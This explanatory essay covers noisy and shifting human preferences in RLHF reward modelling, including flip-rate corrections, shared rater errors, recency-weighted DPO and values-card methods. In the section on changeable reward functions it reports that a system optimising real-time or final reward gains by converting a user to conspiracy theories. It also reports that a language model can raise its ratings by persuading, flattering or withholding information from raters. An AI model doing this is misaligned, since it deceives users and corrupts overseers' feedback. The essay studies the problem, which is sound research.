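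However, mistakes may be more common on difficult comparisons. Raters are more likely to miss an error in a long technical response than in a short one. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore lets the probability of a flipped label depend on the content and on how the two responses compare. The method assumes that people's intended choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that outside causes, such as distraction or deliberate tampering, then reverse some of them.

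Letting the flip probability vary between pairs is more realistic than assuming a constant rate, but it makes close calls harder to separate from clear choices with many mistakes. If the probability can vary freely, either could explain any narrow recorded margin, so the method must rely on assumptions about which kinds of pairs produce mistakes. A developer could check these assumptions by measuring flip rates on easy questions of different lengths and subjects.

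### Errors that raters share

Collecting more labels helps only if raters make different mistakes. Suppose that each rater prefers the same response but has a 20% chance of choosing the wrong one. If the mistakes are independent, a majority vote quickly removes most of them. If 20% of comparisons mislead everyone, for example because one response contains a convincing falsehood, adding raters makes no difference:

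| Raters per comparison | Wrong majority with independent mistakes | Wrong majority with shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 20% |
| 25 | Under 0.1% | 20% |

Shared mistakes are also hard to detect, because raters who are misled the same way each time have a measured flip rate of zero.

The corrected loss can even make shared mistakes worse. Suppose 90% of raters choose a response because they all missed the same error in it. With an assumed flip rate of 5%, the correction raises this to 94% and widens the margin in favour of the wrong response from 2.20 to 2.83.

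Fatigue could produce shared errors if it leads raters to take the same shortcut. If raters always choose the longer response when tired, and are tired for 20% of their judgements, their labels will favour the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time. The reward model will learn a margin of 0.41 that reflects only length, and more labels will make that estimate more precise. Shuffling the comparisons prevents the errors from concentrating on the same items, but the preference for length remains. Ghafouri and colleagues claim that inconsistent raters are more lenient about harm, which would be another error that does not average out.

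A software bug can have the same effect as a shared mistake. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data months after its release.

Training several reward models and comparing their scores does not remove shared errors either. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) use a reward model with several outputs that each score a response. They train the language model on a mixture of the most confident output's score and the worst-case score across the outputs, which makes training more cautious where the outputs disagree. But if the labels all favour the same mistake, the outputs will probably agree on it.

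Where experts are available, their judgements can help reveal mistakes that raters share. Yan and colleagues found about 70% consistency between human annotators and domain experts. If the experts were always right and independent flips caused all the disagreement, raters would flip 30% of their answers and agree with themselves on only 58% of retested comparisons. If they instead agreed with themselves on 80%, and flips were equally likely on every item, the flip rate would be 11.3%. The raters' usual answers would then contradict the experts on about 24% of comparisons, and asking the same raters again would not correct these errors.

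Questions of taste and values have no such experts. Developers can still look for errors caused by working conditions if they randomly assign the same comparisons to rested raters and raters near the end of a shift. If the tired group chose longer responses more often, the difference would measure an effect of fatigue that agreement within either group might not reveal.

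## When a person's values change: which answer should the reward model learn?

Corrections for flipped labels assume that the rater has a single preference to recover. But a rater may hold one clear view at the start of a study and a different one at the end. Suppose that he takes part in five sessions of kidney allocation and keeps seeing these two patients, who are otherwise alike:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
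|---|---|---|
| Years on the waiting list | 10 | 3 |
| Years of life gained from the transplant | 5 | 20 |

In the first session, the rater gives the kidney to Patient A, who has waited longest, but in the last he gives it to Patient B, who has the most years of life to gain. He rarely wavers within either session, so a flip rate does not describe this change. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, their average or something else, and they argue that the answer depends on why the preference changed.

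### Four possible targets

The first answer is the better guide if the rater grew tired. He may have read every line in the first session but by the fifth looked only at the years of life gained. The first answer is the worse guide if he began with a familiar rule, such as first come, first served, and had not yet thought about what a transplant achieves. A model trained on that answer would keep applying a rule he has abandoned.

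The latest answer is better if the rater learned from the cases. After 300 comparisons, he may have noticed how much more some patients gain from a kidney than others. But the latest answer is a poor choice if the change came from fatigue or outside pressure, and he may change again in a sixth session. Keswani and colleagues suggest that some raters have not yet settled on a preference, in which case developers should show them more cases before deciding what the model should learn.

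Averaging works well when a rater's answers vary around a steady view, because the variations partly cancel out, but this rater's view changed. If he chooses Patient A 90% of the time in the first session and 10% of the time in the last, pooling the two sessions gives 50% and a reward margin of zero. The model would then score the patients equally, although he strongly preferred one of them in each session. The average also depends on when he changed. If he completed three sessions before the change and two after it, the average would favour his old view only because he had expressed it more often.

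In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) make a related objection to averaging values across a population. People's values can improve as they face new situations and notice things they had overlooked, and an average discards what they have learned.

The fourth target is the answer that the rater would endorse on reflection, when rested and fully informed. It could match either his first or his last answer, depending on which one holds up. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe two ways to find this answer, but doubt that either will work. One is to put people in ideal conditions for judging, but philosophers have set very demanding standards for these conditions. Roderick Firth, for example, required the ideal observer to know everything. The other is to infer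 the reflective view from ordinary, imperfect answers. This fails because different combinations of values and mistakes can produce the same answers. The rater's last choice could come from a careful person who cares about years of life, or from a tired person who still cares about waiting time.

A developer could approximate reflection by showing a rested rater both of his answers and asking which he stands by. This third answer would be useful evidence, but it would also be given under particular conditions, and he might revise it too.

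### A model in which the person can change

The choice of target matters more when an AI system can influence the person who scores it. To study this, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a system that acts step by step. In the standard model, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the result.

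Their extension adds the person's cognitive state, written θ, which covers anything that affects the person's judgements, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the world. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same action can get a high score from a person today and a low one from the same person next month. The developer must then decide which scores to add up. Three of the options are:

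real-time reward = sum over all steps of the score from the person as he is at that step

initial reward = sum over all steps of the score from the person as he was at the start

final reward = sum over all steps of the score from the person as he is at the end

In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. The two versions of Bob score the actions as follows:

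| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system acts five times and Bob starts in his original state. If it always does nothing, he stays as he is and the real-time reward is 5 × 10, or 50. If it always shows conspiracy theories, original Bob scores the first step at −100, and the new Bob scores the other four at 100 each. The total is 300, so a system trained on real-time reward would convert him. With only two steps, doing nothing would score higher, 20 to 0. The incentive to convert him appears with three steps, when the later rewards are enough to outweigh the initial −100.

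Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. For five steps, the formulas give these totals:

| Objective | Whose scores count | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step | 50 | 300 |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | 50 | 500 |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | 50 | −500 |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have been without the system | 50 | −500 |
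| Constrained real-time reward | Bob at each step, but the system may not alter how he develops | 50 | Not allowed |
| Myopic reward | Bob now, looking only one step ahead | 10 | −100 |
| Privileged reward | One version of Bob, chosen by the developer | 50 (original) or −500 (theorist) | −500 (original) or 500 (theorist) |
| ParetoUD | Every version of Bob, none of whom may do worse than with no system | 50 (original), −500 (theorist) | Not allowed, because original Bob does worse |

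Final reward gives the strongest incentive to change Bob, because his original objections no longer count. The system can earn more reward by changing his values even if it acts only once. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to RLHF, in which people judge a response after reading it. A language model can therefore earn higher ratings by persuading or flattering its raters, or by hiding information from them.

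Initial reward protects Bob here only because he starts with a view most readers would want to protect. If he started as a conspiracy theorist, the same objective would keep him one, even if he later had doubts. It can also push a person into a state where he no longer has the wishes it follows. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that followed his initial wishes would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then score each step at −10.

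The objectives that avoid these outcomes have other problems. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD often permit only inaction, which would defeat the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. Privileged reward works if the developer picks the right version of the person, but how to pick that version is the original problem.

### The same numbers in a different story

The result for real-time reward depends on comparing scores from different versions of Bob. If conspiracy-theorist Bob used a narrower scale, giving 10 and −10 instead of 100 and −100, converting Bob would yield −100 + 4 × 10 = −60. Doing nothing would then score higher however long the system ran. Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers as plausible illustrations and acknowledge that such comparisons are contested.

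Reward models have a similar problem, because a Bradley-Terry model learns wider score margins from a rater who answers more consistently. If the kidney rater wavered less in the last session than in the first, the model would learn wider margins from his last answers, even if he cared no more about the decision than before.

Even with reliable scores, we would still have to decide which version of a person to follow. Carroll and colleagues reuse Bob's numbers for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise. When she is tired, she dislikes nudges, but after exercising she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would side with the original Bob and the energised Diana. But the two cases are mathematically identical, so no formula that uses only the scores and how they change can give both answers.

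The kidney rater's choices have the same limitation. If he chose Patient A in the first session and Patient B in the last, the record doesn't show whether he reconsidered or stopped reading. Unlike in Bob's case, no AI system stood to benefit from changing his values, because he was choosing between hypothetical patients in a survey. That would change if an assistant explained the cases to him and developers trained it on his approval. The assistant could then score well by steering him towards whichever rule was easiest to satisfy.

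### Giving recent answers more weight

Some training methods take a side in advance. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose non-stationary DPO, a version of direct preference optimisation that gives recent labels more weight. They apply the same weights to an ordinary reward model, where the loss is

loss = sum over all labels of γ^(T − t − 1) × (−log σ(margin))

T is the current time step, t is the step at which the rater gave the label, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. A label from the most recent step has a weight of 1. If γ is 0.95, a label 14 steps older counts about half as much, and one 99 steps older counts less than 1% as much. As γ approaches 1, the formula approaches the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

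The researchers tested the method on Llama-2-7B with simulated changes of preference. They measured pairwise accuracy on separate test data:

- In one test, the preferences moved gradually from those of Americans to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil, using survey data. Accuracy was above 60% with the weights and around 55% without them.
- In another, one AI reward model labelled the early data and a different one labelled the later data. When the switch came late and affected most labels, the weights raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points.
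- When preferences did not change, the weighted and unweighted methods performed about equally well.

Simply adding the date to each prompt did not help much.

These tests show that the method can follow a change in preferences, but not that it should. The test labels always came from the newest preferences, so the experiments treated the latest answer as correct. The simulated raters also did not get tired. In one set of experiments, the researchers calculated γ from the time of the switch, which a developer working with real people would not know.

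The kidney rater shows what happens when the reason for the change is unknown. Suppose that γ is 0.5 and each session is one time step, so the five sessions have weights of 0.06, 0.13, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The table gives the share of choices for Patient A, who has waited longest, in three invented cases:

| What happened to the rater | Sessions 1–3 | Sessions 4–5 | Preference the model should learn | Learned with equal weights | Learned with recent answers weighted |
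|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He changed his mind | 90% | 10% | 10% | 58% | 28% |
| He got tired and read only the years of life gained | 90% | 10% | 90% | 58% | 28% |
| He got tired and clicked at random | 90% | 50% | 90% | 74% | 59% |

If he changed his mind, the weights correct the model, which would otherwise give the kidney to the wrong patient. If he was taking a shortcut, the same weights make the model choose the wrong patient, when equal weights would have led to the right choice. Random clicking does less harm, because Patient A still gets the higher reward, but the margin shrinks from 1.05 to 0.37.

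Weighting also reduces the information available from the labels. With a γ of 0.95 and labels spread evenly over 100 steps, the weighted labels carry about 39% as much information as the same number of equally weighted ones. Son and colleagues had 10,000 or more comparisons in their language-model tests, which may be why they saw no loss when preferences were steady. The same reduction would matter more for a model of one rater with 300 answers.

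Keswani and colleagues conclude that reweighting suits legitimate changes of view, while methods that correct for noisy labels suit random inconsistency. A developer therefore has to know which kind of change occurred before choosing a method. Timing can partly help, because fatigue from the task should fade between sessions. A developer could give more weight to later sessions but less to the last questions in each, although this would not help with lasting boredom.

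### Asking for reasons as well as choices

Keswani and colleagues describe the missing reasons as a fundamental limitation of learning from choices and call for data on how people reason. But they asked their own raters to explain their decisions only once, after the fifth session, so the answers cannot show whether anyone's reasons changed along with their choices.

Klingefjord and colleagues developed a fuller method and tried it with 500 Americans. They define a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when choosing and cares about for their own sake. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a close conversation, but only the second check reflects a value.

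The method has three steps:

1. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asks the participant how an AI system should respond to a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. If the participant replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks about real choices and what the participant paid attention to in making them. It turns the answers into a short "values card", which the participant can edit.
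2. GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one value to another. Each participant reads three and says whether the person became wiser.
3. If most participants agree, the researchers record the second value as wiser than the first in that context. Together these links form a "moral graph", and an algorithm originally designed to rank web pages finds the values that come out on top.

A new value counts as wiser if it clarifies what really mattered about the old one, or balances it against something else that matters. This gives a developer a way to interpret the kidney rater's change. He might explain it in any of these ways:

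| The rater's explanation | What it suggests | What the model should learn |
|---|---|---|
| He had favoured long waits because those patients seemed to be losing the most life, and then saw that years gained measured this better | The new value clarifies the old one | The latest answer |
| He follows the waiting list unless one patient would gain far more years | Both values matter, and he is working out how to balance them | A rule that uses both facts |
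| He had stopped reading the other lines | Fatigue | The first answer |

Choices alone cannot show why a person changed an answer. Many people who change one may not have done so because of further thought or discussion. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retests, few of the reversals came from participants who said that thought or discussion had changed their minds.

### Whether reasons are steadier than choices

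About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and the same share thought the final moral graph was fair even if their own value was not voted the wisest. These figures measure satisfaction, and a person could be satisfied with one values card this week and a different one next week.

In a direct test, raters would repeat comparisons and give their reasons in the first and last sessions. People who had not seen the raters' choices would then sort the reasons into categories. The researchers would need to correct for matches that occur by chance, because broad reasons match easily.

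Broad reasons may also be too vague to decide a case. The kidney rater could cite fairness in every session, first to favour the patient who had waited longest and later to favour the one with the most life to gain. His reasons would look stable while his choices reversed. The values cards may have the same problem. When Klingefjord and colleagues mixed cards written for different questions, participants chose cards from other questions 38.3% of the time and cards from their own question 38.2%. The researchers take this as evidence that the values generalise to new situations, but it could also mean that some cards are too general to distinguish between situations.

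### Why stated reasons can mislead

People do not always know why they made a choice. In Wu's experiment with secretly swapped answers, some raters gave reasons for a choice they had not made. In the five-session kidney study, the raters with the most stable answers said more facts had mattered to them than their choices suggested.

Asking about values can also change them. Klingefjord and colleagues report that participants came away with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. They count this in the method's favour, and it may well be moral learning. But the card may then partly record a preference constructed during the interview, in which an AI system chose the questions and drafted the result. This is a mild form of the problem in Bob's case, since the system that records a person's values can also shape them.

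The stories may also bias the votes, because GPT-4 wrote each one to make the move from one value to another look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The researchers acknowledge that the model could bias the results. A simple check would be to give some participants the same two values in the opposite order, with an equally sympathetic story. If most people approved of both moves, their votes would reflect the stories more than the values.

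Reasons are most useful when developers can test them against later choices. If the kidney rater says he follows the waiting list unless another patient would gain at least ten more years of life, that rule predicts his answers to new pairs. A developer could show him such pairs after a few days' rest, some with a difference just above ten years and some just below. If his choices switched near ten years, the developer could train the model on the rule with some confidence. If he kept choosing whoever had waited longest, or whoever would gain the most years, his explanation would be a poor guide to how he decides.
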